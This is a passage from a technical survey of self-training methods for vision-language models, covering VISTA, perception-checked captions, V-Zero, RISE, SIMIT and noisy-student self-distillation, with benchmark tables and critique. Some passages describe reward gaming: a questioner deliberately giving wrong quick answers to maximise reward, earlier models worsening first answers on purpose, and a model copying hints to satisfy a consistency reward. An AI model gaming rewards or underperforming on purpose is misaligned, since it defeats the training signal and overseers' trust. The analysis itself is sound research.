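Zhong and colleagues also used VISTA's data for DPO. They paired each correct rationale with a randomly chosen wrong one for the same question. To the DPO loss, they added half the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct rationale, averaged over its tokens. Mixed preference optimization adds the same kind of term. The comparison method, IRPO, uses the same loss but trains only on the model's ordinary attempts.

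The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B after one round. In the last two rows, GRPO starts from the fine-tuned models.

| Training | SLAKE | VQA-Rad | Geometry3K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM | 76.06 | 69.72 | 29.95 | 58.58 |
| VISTA, fine-tuning | 80.85 | 74.10 | 32.28 | 62.41 |
| IRPO | 86.20 | 74.10 | 29.11 | 63.14 |
| VISTA, DPO | 89.01 | 76.89 | 29.45 | 65.12 |
| ReST-EM, then GRPO | 84.51 | 78.09 | 32.45 | 65.02 |
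| VISTA, then GRPO | 85.35 | 79.28 | 32.61 | 65.75 |

Unlike in the R3V experiments, preference pairs sorted by final answer worked well here, adding 4.6 points to ReST-EM's average and 2.7 to VISTA's. All of that gain came from the medical questions. On Geometry3K, DPO scored 2.8 points below fine-tuning on VISTA's data. Preference pairs may work for yes-or-no questions even if the reasoning in them is poor, because rejecting one of two possible answers teaches the other. Rejecting a wrong answer to an open geometry problem gives the model much less information about the right one.

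GRPO cut the VISTA model's lead over the ReST-EM model from 3.8 points to 0.7. Better training data for the first stage matters less if reinforcement learning follows. GRPO's average also roughly equals that of three rounds of VISTA's fine-tuning (65.87), though the fine-tuned model is much better at geometry, at 37.27%. GRPO may have done worse at geometry because it cut training attempts off at 512 tokens, while the other methods allowed 2,048.

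### Losses outside the training tasks

To test out-of-distribution performance, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for one round on either SLAKE or Geometry3K, then evaluated it on other benchmarks, including MathVerse, which has math problems with diagrams, and BLINK-Twice, which tests careful perception.

| Trained on | Tested on | Seed model | STaR | ReST-EM | R3V | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
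| SLAKE | MMMU (medicine) | 16.34 | 16.34 | 14.04 | 14.78 | 17.64 |
| SLAKE | BLINK-Twice | 49.35 | 49.78 | 47.62 | 44.73 | 51.23 |
| Geometry3K | MathVerse | 17.08 | 16.54 | 15.52 | 12.34 | 21.76 |
| Geometry3K | BLINK-Twice | 39.17 | 39.89 | 37.95 | 37.81 | 40.26 |

ReST-EM and R3V lowered the model's scores on all four tests. R3V caused the larger drop on three of them, including MathVerse, where the score fell from 17.08% to 12.34%. VISTA raised the MathVerse score to 21.76%. R3V had improved scores on new benchmarks in Cheng and colleagues' tests, but they had pooled rationales from several tasks. Training on a single narrow task probably explains part of the drop.

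Further rounds widened the gap on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. Models trained on SLAKE with the older methods generally got worse on PathVQA from round to round, while those trained with VISTA kept improving. Zhong and colleagues attribute the older methods' decline to overfitting to easy questions.

Guo and colleagues found no such harm on MathVerse. Five rounds of plain filtered fine-tuning, with eight attempts per question, raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 22.46% to 27.79%. They trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems from several sources and started from the untouched model, without a seed stage. Self-training with the ordinary answer filter can improve results on new problems when the training set is broader.

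The table has no column for the distilled model, so it can't show whether the teacher's rationales would have transferred better than VISTA's.

### No scores for the untouched model

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives scores for Qwen2.5-VL before the seed stage. The headline gain of 13.66 points for the smaller model is the difference between the seed model and VISTA's third round, so it does not measure whether the seed stage helped or hurt.

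The next table roughly compares other teams' published scores for the untouched 3-billion-parameter model with the scores of the seed model and VISTA's best.

| Test | Untouched, as measured elsewhere | Seed | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 61.30 | 67.04 | 84.23 |
| VQA-Rad | 62.01 | 64.14 | 76.10 |
| MMMU, medicine | 44.12 | 16.34 | 17.64 |
| ChartQA | 84.0 | 60.82 | 62.09 |
| MathVerse | 47.6 or 31.2 | 17.08 | 21.76 |

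The first three untouched scores come from Huang and colleagues. The ChartQA score and the higher MathVerse score come from the model's developers, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*. The lower MathVerse score comes from *InternVL3.5* (2025) and covers only the version of MathVerse in which the image contains the whole problem.

On the medical training tasks, the seed model starts above the untouched one, so VISTA's gains look real. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports that the untouched 7-billion-parameter model scores 64.6% on closed SLAKE questions and 66.2% on closed VQA-Rad ones, close to Huang and colleagues' 65.71% and 68.75%. The seed model scored 79.15% and 70.52%, so measuring from it probably understates the total gain on SLAKE.

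On the other three tests, every trained model scores far below the published figure for the untouched one. Some of the gap comes from different conditions. For example, Zhong and colleagues used only part of ChartQA and limited the size of training images. But a lack of knowledge can't easily explain the models' MMMU scores, because most MMMU questions are multiple choice and random guessing would beat 16%. The prompt asks for a short word or phrase, and an answer that can't be extracted counts as wrong, so the models may often have answered in a form that the scoring rejected. VISTA's rise on MathVerse could then partly come from recovering something that the seed stage had damaged. Running the same tests on the untouched model would settle the question.

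Qwen2.5-VL already had some self-training before any of these methods. Bai and colleagues trained it on rationales from an intermediate version of the model, keeping those that matched known answers and filtering out steps that ignored or misread the image. Every method in this comparison therefore adds to that earlier self-training.

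## Perception-verified self-training: right answers from misread images

A science question from M3CoT shows how a model can misread an image and still answer correctly. The picture shows two jars of particles, labelled with the particles' mass and average speed, and the question asks which sample is hotter. Temperature depends on average kinetic energy, so mass and speed are enough to answer. Models trained with STaR and R3V instead compared the particles' colours and shapes, and described purple and green particles that weren't there. Both still chose the right sample, so a filter that checks only answers would keep their rationales, and the next round would train the model to describe things that aren't in the image.

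Such cases are common. For *Do You See Me* (2025), annotators read the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older commercial model. Among the responses that ended in a right answer, 29.0% had visual errors and only 54.8% had no errors of any kind. Weaker models can do far worse. When Cheng and colleagues manually checked R3V's rationales, 8% to 70% were fully correct, depending on the task.

*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) measures this problem with the Language Shortcut Rate. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tries to answer the question using only the part of a response that describes the image. The rate is the share of all responses in which the original answer was right but the judge fails. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge fails on 12 of those 60, the rate is 12%, and a fifth of the right answers lack an adequate description.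 The measure also counts descriptions that are true but too short, so it overstates misreading.

Conversely, *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a rationale can describe the image faithfully and still reach a wrong answer through bad reasoning.

### Checking a caption without labels

VISTA checks the model's attention for signs that it is neglecting the image. In June 2026, Sharma and colleagues took the more direct approach of having the model describe the image and then comparing the description with the image. Each response has a caption, reasoning and a conclusion. The caption must describe whatever is relevant to the question and copy out all text in the image.

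The datasets have no reference captions, so Sharma and colleagues built an automatic check called PerceptEval. It works as follows.

1. A text-recognition program reads the text in the image and marks the boxes that contain it.
2. A small language model converts the caption and the recognized text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The similarity of the two lists is the text score, $s_{\text{text}}$.
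3. FG-CLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits an image, compares the caption with the picture. This gives the visual score, $s_{\text{vis}}$.
4. The caption passes if both scores are high enough for the kind of image.

With $r$ for the share of the image that the text boxes cover, the conditions are

$$s_{\text{text}}>\tau_{\text{text}}\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{\text{vis}}>\tau_{\text{vis}}\,(1-r),$$

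where $\tau_{\text{text}}$ and $\tau_{\text{vis}}$ are the strictest thresholds. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.3. A page of writing with $r=0.75$ then needs a text score above 0.6 but a visual score of only 0.075, while a photograph without any text needs a visual score above 0.3 and almost any text score will do.

Both scores compare the caption as a whole, so a caption that gives 13 bars for a chart with 14 may score almost the same as the correct one. The check seems better at catching captions that describe the wrong scene or skip the text than small errors in counting or measuring, which matter most in charts and geometry. It also tests only the caption, so the reasoning that follows could still contradict it.

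To test PerceptEval, three people judged 100 captions written by LLaVA-1.5, half of which the check had accepted. Sharma and colleagues report strong agreement, and the check tended to reject good captions more than accept bad ones. All 100 captions came from language questions whose images are mostly text, so the test provides little evidence of how well the check works on photographs or diagrams.

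### Sorting attempts into three groups

The caption check and the answer key together sort the model's attempts.

| Caption | Answer | Group | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | right | easy | from the start |
| passes | wrong | medium | new reasoning, added in the second stage |
| fails | right or wrong | hard | none |

The group names don't quite match how difficult the questions are. The "hard" group includes right answers with bad captions, even when the question is simple. For example, the rationale may describe particles that aren't in the image.

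In the first stage, the model repeatedly generates responses and trains on the easy group until validation accuracy stops rising. The second stage adds the medium group. Its captions passed the check, so the error is probably in the reasoning. The model gets the image, the question and its own caption, then writes new reasoning and a new conclusion. If the conclusion now matches the answer key, the original caption and the new reasoning become a training example.

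Like VISTA, this method keeps the opening of a failed attempt and replaces the rest, but it always cuts at the end of the caption. The questions are multiple choice, so retrying also gives the model another chance to guess the right answer.

The second stage can only recover attempts that read the image well but still reached a wrong answer, and on some tasks these may be rare. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the mistakes Qwen3-VL-8B made on three sets of visual mathematics problems. Claude traced 86.9% of the wrong answers to misreading the image. On problems like these, the medium group would be small.

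### Whether the checker is a teacher

PerceptEval's three components never write captions, rationales or answers, so the model still produces all of its own training text. Sharma and colleagues also did not use GPT-4o's rationales for a warm-up. Their main method has no teacher under the usual definition of distillation.

However, FG-CLIP and the text reader determine which captions the vision-language model learns from, and they bring in knowledge of images that the model may lack. Sharma and colleagues call the check unsupervised, but this is true only in the sense that it needs no labelled captions. The rest of the training signal comes from the answer key.

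In one side experiment, a real teacher, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters, wrote captions for the hard group, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on those examples in a third stage. Accuracy on language questions rose only from 64.93% to 65.40%, which is one more right answer if, as the scores suggest, the test has 211 questions. The hard group had already shrunk from 46% of the data to 10% by the last round, so there was little left to gain. The teacher was also weaker than the smaller model before training, scoring 32.7% on these questions in the caption format compared with 40.3%.

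### Gains over STaR and R3V

Sharma and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four domains in M3CoT. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. "LLaVA" is LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Qwen" is Qwen2-VL-7B, and "Verified" is the full two-stage method.

| Domain | Model | Short answers | STaR | R3V | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | LLaVA | 46.45 | 48.82 | 50.24 | 64.93 |
| Language | Qwen | 76.78 | 75.83 | 76.78 | 78.67 |
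| Common sense | LLaVA | 60.22 | 64.98 | 65.49 | 72.74 |
| Common sense | Qwen | 80.22 | 78.02 | 78.68 | 82.42 |
| Social science | LLaVA | 34.24 | 41.88 | 42.20 | 46.56 |
| Social science | Qwen | 45.22 | 46.50 | 44.90 | 49.04 |
| Natural science | LLaVA | 46.10 | 53.90 | 51.34 | 58.24 |
| Natural science | Qwen | 65.39 | 66.67 | 63.86 | 68.45 |

The verified models lead in every row, but their margins vary widely. The headline gain of "up to 16%" is LLaVA's lead over STaR on language questions. Averaged over the four domains, the lead over STaR is 8.2 points for LLaVA, a model from 2023, and 2.9 for the stronger Qwen. On average, neither STaR nor R3V beats plain fine-tuning on short answers with Qwen, while the verified model beats it by 2.7 points.

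The larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA also gained less. The lead over STaR was 4.8 points on language and 0.4 on common sense, and the trained model scored lower on language than the trained 7-billion-parameter one. LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, did better, reaching 72.0% on language, compared with 64.0% with R3V.

The baselines were weaker than their original versions. Sharma and colleagues ran STaR without worked examples in the prompt and R3V without its GPT-4o warm-up. These changes put all the methods on an equal footing, but Cheng and colleagues designed R3V around a warm-up.

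Filtering by answer can also reinforce a model's bias toward one answer letter. LLaVA tends to pick option A. In domains where A is also the most common right answer, self-training can teach it to choose A regardless of the rationale, and Sharma and colleagues observed that this could make training collapse. They prevented it by matching the proportions of answer letters in the generated data to those in the full training set.

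The evidence outside the training tasks is limited. After training on natural science, LLaVA scored 36.5% on the science part of MMMU, compared with 33.8% for R3V and 32.4% for STaR. These scores are consistent with a test of 74 questions, so the leads would be only two and three questions. On the text-reading part of HallusionBench, a test designed to provoke visual mistakes, the model trained on language questions scored 60.1%, compared with 55.2% for R3V and 54.5% for STaR.

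### What the caption check adds

Earlier work also asks for a caption first. LLaVA-CoT's responses include one, and *See, Think, Learn* uses a see-before-thinking template for self-training. The ablations with LLaVA-1.5-7B measure the effects of writing a caption and checking it separately.

| Version | Language | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, answer filter only | 49.76 | 62.42 |
| First stage, answer and caption filters | 60.66 | 69.45 |
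| Easy and medium groups together from the start | 57.34 | 65.05 |
| Full method | 64.93 | 72.74 |
| Full method, text score only | 61.13 | 60.44 |
| Full method, visual score only | 56.87 | 69.89 |

With the answer filter alone, the caption format does about as well as STaR on language and slightly worse on common sense. Adding the caption check raises accuracy by 10.9 and 7.0 points, which is most of the method's advantage. The second stage adds another 4.3 and 3.3 points, but only if the medium group is added late. Mixing it in from the start gives lower scores than leaving it out.

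As one would expect, the check's text score helps more with language questions, whose images are full of text, and its visual score helps more with common-sense questions about everyday scenes.

The caption check also shrinks the training set, and there was no comparison with dropping the same number of rationales at random, which would have isolated the effect of quality. But the smaller size probably doesn't explain the gain. In M-STAR, random selection made results worse. Here, fine-tuning LLaVA on only the short answers to the questions that survived both filters gave 45.3% on language, below the 46.5% from the full set.

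Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the rationales describe the images better, so Sharma and colleagues had three experts rank anonymous rationales for 50 questions per domain that every method had answered correctly. The verified model's rationales ranked highest in all four domains. Because all the answers were correct, differences in accuracy can't explain this result, but the ranking doesn't measure how many of the winning rationales still misread the image.

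### Handing a model a misleading rationale

Reinforcement learning with an answer key has the same weakness. *More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision-language models trained this way still miss or invent visual details and reason inconsistently, largely because the reward depends only on the final answer. A team at Apple tested how closely such models' answers follow their reasoning in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (February 2026).

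The team asked five reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions about counting and spatial relations. In the "Wrong-Think" condition, the model has to continue a rationale that begins with a false statement supporting a randomly chosen wrong option. For a question about where the yellow apples are in a picture, the right option is "bottom right", but the planted text puts them at the top. A model called SpaceR explained that the apples were in the top box and concluded that they were "located at the top", but then answered "bottom right".

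Accuracy dropped substantially in this condition, but the drop varied widely between models. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker mostly followed the planted text, and the probability they gave to the right option fell close to zero. SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial kept more of their right answers, often by contradicting their own rationales. Adding "But I think" after the false statement restored much of the lost accuracy, so the models could often still find the right answer.

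The team also tested the idea on visual grounding, planting text that named the wrong side of the image. The average overlap between predicted and true boxes fell by 11% for Vision-R1, 19% for Video-R1, 22% for VLAA-Thinker and 80% for SpaceR. SpaceR could ignore its rationale on multiple-choice questions, but evidently not when drawing boxes. But only 45% of its boxes moved in the misleading direction, so the planted text may have disrupted its output as much as steered it.

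### How often the answer contradicts the rationale

The Apple team used a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, to check whether each rationale's conclusion matched the final answer. People also checked 600 outputs from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial and found that the rationale and answer agreed in 70.8% of them. Qwen3-32B was slightly stricter, finding agreement in 65.3%, and it matched the human verdict 91.8% of the time.

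Two thirds of the outputs behind the 29.2% figure came from prompts with planted text, so it is not a rate for normal use. The team also found that the models that best resisted planted text were the most inconsistent. But contradictions also occurred on ordinary prompts. When the misleading statement was a caption before the question instead of part of the rationale, 10% to 15% of all outputs had a right answer that contradicted the reasoning.

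These models may hardly need their rationales for such questions. Replacing the rationales with an empty remark changed accuracy by no more than 2.3 points for any model on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, which requires several steps, it raised two models' accuracy by more than 5 points.

In periodic tests during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose while agreement between rationale and answer generally fell, even on ordinary prompts. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the size of this decline is uncertain.

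### Consequences for an answer filter

An answer filter would accept SpaceR's response about the apples. Because the rationale is much longer than the answer, most of the fine-tuning update would teach the model to place the apples at the top. If a model's answers depend little on its rationales, a right answer is also only weak evidence that the rationale is sound.

How often this happens in self-training is unknown. None of the five models was trained by filtered fine-tuning on its own rationales, and some were trained on a teacher's reasoning before reinforcement learning. Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO both reward a rationale only for its final answer, so a similar drift is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring agreement after each round of a STaR-style loop. The errors were also planted, and a model writing its own rationale from the start will make other mistakes and may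 be more likely to act on them.

A filter could remove contradictory rationales with fairly little compute, since comparing a conclusion with an answer doesn't require the image. It would miss the rationale about coloured particles, whose false observations led to the answer the model gave. PerceptEval might catch those observations in a caption, but it would pass a response with a good caption and reasoning that contradicts the answer. Nobody has yet combined the two checks in self-training.

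Rewarding consistency directly also has a risk. The Apple team tried giving credit only when the answer was right and the rationale agreed with it, which kept the two aligned. But when they also included true and false hints in the training prompts, the model learned to copy the hints, because copying a true one was an easy way to be both right and consistent. In one test, a false caption described the item between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates as celery sticks. The model repeated this in its rationale and answered "celery sticks", so its rationale and answer agreed, but the picture showed carrots.

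## V-Zero and noisy-student self-distillation: training without an answer key

Nearly every method so far has depended on known answers, even when the model wrote all of its own training text. Without an answer key or a teacher, a model can learn only from its own outputs, which brought little improvement in the experiments already described. M-STAR did no better when it added questions with answers chosen by vote, and Sherlock's online rounds added about one point.

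Two methods from 2026 produced larger gains. V-Zero has a model write questions about unlabeled images and treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct. Noisy-student self-distillation trains a model to respond to a degraded image as it would to the clean one, without selecting any answer as correct.

### Questions and answers from one model

*V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-VL, either the 3- or the 7-billion-parameter version. One copy, the questioner, writes questions, and the other, the solver, answers them. A round of training runs as follows.

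1. The questioner looks at an image and writes a description, a question with four options, and its own answer. The prompt tells it to give this answer without thinking.
2. The solver, which stays frozen for now, reasons through the question ten times. Its most common answer becomes the pseudo-answer, and the share of attempts that agree with it is the confidence $c$.
3. GRPO trains the questioner, using a reward based on $c$ and the quick answer.
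4. The trained questioner writes a question for each image, and the solver votes on the answers again. Only questions with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.8 stay in the training set.
5. GRPO trains the solver on these questions. A new attempt earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Wang and colleagues ran two rounds on 4,000 images, mostly geometry diagrams, and ignored the questions and answers that came with them. The images came from collections built for training reasoning models, so someone had already picked pictures that support hard questions.

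### Rewarding questions that need thought

The questioner's reward compares its quick answer with the solver's reasoned one:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(c,\,1-c) & \text{if the quick answer matches the pseudo-answer,}\\ 0.5\,c & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

A badly formatted question gets a reward of −1. If nine of the ten reasoned attempts agree with the quick answer, the question is probably easy, and the reward is only 0.1. If five agree with it, the solver's answers are inconsistent, and the reward is 0.5. If nine attempts agree on a different answer, the reward is 0.45, because reasoning seems to correct a wrong quick answer.

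This design gives weaker protection against cheating by the questioner than Wang and colleagues argue. They reason that nonsense questions produce scattered votes and easy ones produce agreement. But if a question makes no sense and the solver picks among the four options at random, the leading option still gets about 42% of ten votes on average. The question then earns a reward of about 0.26, while a clear, easy question that the solver always answers correctly earns nothing.

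The questioner could also write an easy question and deliberately give the wrong quick answer. All ten reasoned attempts would then disagree with it, earning the maximum reward of 0.5. In early versions of Octopus and of the visual grounding experiment, models similarly made their first answers worse on purpose. Wang and colleagues tracked the format and difficulty of the questions, but not the accuracy of the quick answers. The questions grew somewhat harder, with a larger model rating their average difficulty at 0.52 before training and 0.60 after two rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

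The confidence filter also has a gap, because it passes nearly all questions that the solver answers at random. With ten votes and four options, the leading option always gets at least three votes, so the lower limit of 0.3 removes almost nothing. In practice, the filter mainly removes easy questions.

### V-Zero's results by round

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "With answers" is the 7-billion-parameter model after two passes of GRPO on the human-written questions and answers for the same image collection.

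| Benchmark | 7B, untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | With answers | 3B, untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 54.7 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| MMStar | 63.9 | 65.7 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| MathVision | 25.6 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| MathVerse | 39.6 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 32.1 | 33.4 | 32.6 |
| MathVista | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 70.3 | 62.2 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
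| LogicVista | 47.2 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| Average | 49.9 | 51.2 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.8 |

V-Zero raised the larger model's average by 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for training with answers. More than half of V-Zero's lead comes from MMMU. On the other five benchmarks, it averages 50.5, against 49.9 for the model trained with answers. The second round's gain also comes almost entirely from MMMU, since the other scores changed by only 0.1 points on average. Some of the tests are also small. The MathVision version used here has 304 questions, so the rise from 25.6% to 27.0% is about four more correct answers.

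Even so, a model trained on its own pseudo-answers performed surprisingly close to one trained on real answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the questioner's varied questions were more useful than a fixed set. A fairer test would have given both models the same number of distinct questions.

Training the questioner was essential. Without that training, the solver averaged 45.4 on mathematics, barely above its original 45.2, and its average on general questions fell below the starting point. One reason may be that the untrained questioner formatted only 64.9% of its questions correctly, compared with 99.1% after one round. The contrast between quick and reasoned answers mattered less. With a reward based only on the solver's uncertainty, V-Zero kept 2.0 points of its 2.6-point gain on general questions and about half of its 1.7-point gain on mathematics.

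### How a vote can reinforce a shared error

A majority vote picks the model's most common answer, so it does worse than a single attempt when the model usually makes the same mistake. Using the vote as the training target can then make that mistake more common.

A chart has 14 bars, two of which are so close together that the solver often counts them as one. In ten attempts, it answers 13 six times, 14 three times and 12 once. The pseudo-answer is 13, and its confidence of 0.6 passes V-Zero's filter. During training, the solver makes five new attempts, answering 13 in three and 14 in two. GRPO gives these attempts the following advantages.

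| Answer | With the pseudo-answer | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (three attempts) | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| 14 (two attempts) | −1.22 | +1.22 |

Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and penalizes the correct attempts most. If the solver later answered 13 nine times out of ten, the filter would drop the question as too easy, even though the answer was still wrong.

In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) studied BAGEL-7B, which often answered "unanswerable" to questions in VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, even when the picture contained the answer. They trained it with TTRL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards agreement with the model's majority answer. "Unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2% of training steps. Most steps didn't change the model, because all its attempts agreed, and 79.3% of the steps that did change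 it reinforced "unanswerable".

Errors are common in less extreme cases too. In a 500-question test described by Jiang, 24% of the majority-vote answers that survived filtering were wrong, compared with 5.6% of answers calculated by a program. In VisPlay, another loop with a questioner and a solver, the accuracy of pseudo-answers fell from 72% to 61%. The questions also got harder, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the solver got worse.

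A larger vote isn't a reliable fix, because more attempts only give a better estimate of what the model tends to say. EvoLMM, a training loop that rewards the solver for consistent answers, worked best with four to six attempts per question. With twelve, the answers became too uniform to learn from.

### Rewarding agreement between steps

A vote gives equal credit to attempts that reach the same answer by different reasoning. *IREASONER* (Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha, 2026) also rewards attempts for having similar reasoning steps. The solver makes five attempts at each question, and the method takes those with the most common answer. It turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the step is to the average for that position in the rationale. Early steps get the most weight because they usually describe the image.

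Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all eight benchmarks, by up to 2.1 points, after training on 2,500 unlabeled images. Most of the average improvement came from agreement on answers.

| Reward | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 |
| Agreement between steps only | 65.5 |
| Agreement on answers only | 66.5 |
| Both | 66.8 |

Rewarding the steps as well helped most on MathVerse but slightly lowered the scores on ChartQA and MathVista. Rewarding steps can't correct a misreading that all the attempts share. If every attempt miscounts the bars as 13 in its first step, all of them get credit for agreeing.

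Sunil and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but report that the most common answer was right in about 76% of early training steps and 93% of late ones. VisPlay showed the opposite trend. Because the model wrote the questions, no dataset supplied the true answers, and the figures depend on how reliably someone established those answers.

### When the questions go bad

*RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the unreliability of such loops to the questioner. The questioner is rewarded for writing questions that divide the solver's votes, and questions that can't be answered from the image often divide them. It also drifts towards a few kinds of question, such as counting, that easily earn high rewards.

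RISE adds two safeguards. The solver's own model judges whether each question makes sense, whether it can be answered from the image, and whether the voted answer is right. The questioner gets a bonus for kinds of question that have recently been rare. The two roles also take turns every 5 training steps instead of every 20, so each learns from a more recent version of the other.

The next table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over seven benchmarks. It started at 48.17.

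| Version | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long turns, no checks | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Short turns, no checks | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Short turns, with checks | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Full RISE | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

Without checks, shorter turns made the model improve faster at first, then fall more than three points below its starting score. The method still looked successful after 20 or 40 steps. By the later stages, fewer than 10% of the unchecked training examples had both a valid question and a correct answer.

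V-Zero has no such check, and it gives the same reward for dividing the solver's votes. Its two rounds went well, but they don't show whether a longer run would stay stable. In RISE, the judge shares the solver's weights, so it misses many of the same things. It can reject a garbled question more easily than it can detect a bar that the solver has missed.

### Few rounds and uneven tests

In Jiang's survey of November 2026, most loops in which the model writes its own questions about images or videos ran for two to five rounds or as a single continuous run. The longest loop that updated a model's weights ran for nine rounds and used questions from an existing dataset.

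Jiang warns that a score reported only at the end can hide a slow decline. V-Zero and RISE both report scores during training, but very few teams have tracked the accuracy of their pseudo-answers over several rounds. Jiang found only one self-evolving loop whose developers checked whether it kept what it had learned in earlier rounds, and it was built for a model that also generates images.

Differences in testing also make it hard to compare methods across papers. Xu and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 58.7% on MathVista, while Wang and colleagues measured it at 68.2%. That gap is several times larger than either method's gain on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues compare RISE with earlier loops by each method's improvement over its own baseline, which helps. But a model with a lower measured starting score may have more room to improve by learning the expected answer format.

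### Choosing the answer before making the image

SIMIT avoids the vote by having the model invent questions similar to an unlabeled test question, decide on their answers, and only then make images to match. The model doesn't need to know the answer to the test question. For a geometry problem, it might ask for a regular pentagon inside a circle and specify only the centre, the radius and the number of sides. A drawing program then calculates the positions of the corners, so the picture will be accurate even if the model is bad at drawing.

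The same model checks whether each image supports its answer and discards practice questions that are too easy or too hard for it. The remaining examples then go into its prompt, its training data, or both.

Kaya and colleagues tested SIMIT on 17 benchmarks with BAGEL-7B, which can generate images as well as read them. Showing the examples in the prompt gave an average relative gain of 6.98%, and combining this with training gave 7.20%. The best method based on agreement between answers gained 2.07%. An outside model judged 12% of SIMIT's training examples wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for the methods that learn from the model's own answers or judgements.

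SIMIT also corrected 14.4% of the questions that a majority vote had answered wrongly, compared with 9.3% for the strongest competing method. Both methods changed about 2% of the majority vote's correct answers to wrong ones.

The gains vary widely between tasks. With examples in the prompt, scores on the captioning benchmark NoCaps improved by 53.9%, which accounts for nearly half of the average gain. On science diagrams, the best version raised accuracy only from 86.4% to 87.8%. SIMIT also adapts the model to a particular set of test questions. When Kaya and colleagues tried an adapted model on a different kind of task, the average gain was just 0.5%. The method takes 25 times as long as answering directly when it only uses the prompt, and 55 times as long when it also trains the model.

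### The clean image as teacher

*Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (July 2026) uses no pseudo-answers. Its method, NOPD, needs images and questions but no answers. It also needs no other model, since one network serves as both teacher and student.

1. Degrade the image by adding random noise, lowering its resolution, or changing its brightness and contrast.
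2. Have the model write one response to the question while looking at the degraded image. This is the student's response.
3. Show the same model the clean image together with that response, and record how likely it finds every possible next token at each position. These are the teacher's predictions.
4. Update the model so that its predictions from the degraded image move closer to those from the clean one.

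Let $I$ be the clean image, $\tilde I$ the degraded one and $x$ the question. At position $t$ of the response $y$, the student gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)=\pi_\theta(v\mid y_{<t},x,\tilde I)$, and the teacher gives it $q_t(v)=\pi_\theta(v\mid y_{<t},x,I)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\tilde I)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right].$$

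The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two match. Each update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, because otherwise the model could bring the loss to zero by giving the same output for every image.

For example, suppose the next word in a rationale is the length of a side labelled 8. With the clean image, the model gives "8" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2. With the degraded image, it gives each 0.5. This position adds $0.5\log(0.5/0.8)+0.5\log(0.5/0.2)\approx0.22$ to the loss, and training raises the probability of "8". A word such as "therefore" adds nothing to the loss if its probability is the same with either image.

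The gap between the two sets of predictions therefore indicates which parts of a response depend on details of the image. It also gives the model feedback at every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for the whole attempt. Because the clean image contains more information, the teacher's predictions should usually be better.

However, training doesn't correct an error that the model makes on both images. If the model reads the label as 6 in each, the two predictions match and the loss doesn't penalize the mistake. It is also unclear why copying its own clean-image predictions should make the model more accurate on clean images, which the benchmarks use.

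The method may work partly because the teacher shares the student's weights and so improves along with it. Qwen3.5-2B scored 76.1% on MathVista before training. It reached only 76.9% with a teacher frozen at its starting point, but 80.4% with a teacher updated at every step. Without image degradation, the student and teacher are identical, so the loss is always zero. As expected, accuracy on Geometry3K then hardly changed, going from 73.2% to 73.6%.

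### Compared with an answer key and a larger model

The main experiment used the 2,100 training questions in Geometry3K. Both distillation methods used Qwen3.5-27B as the teacher for the smaller student and Qwen2.5-VL-72B for the larger one. Unlike in ordinary distillation, in on-policy distillation the student writes the rationales and the teacher supplies its own predictions at each token, as in NOPD.

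"Others" in the table is the average of MathVista, MathVision, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, calculated from the separate scores.

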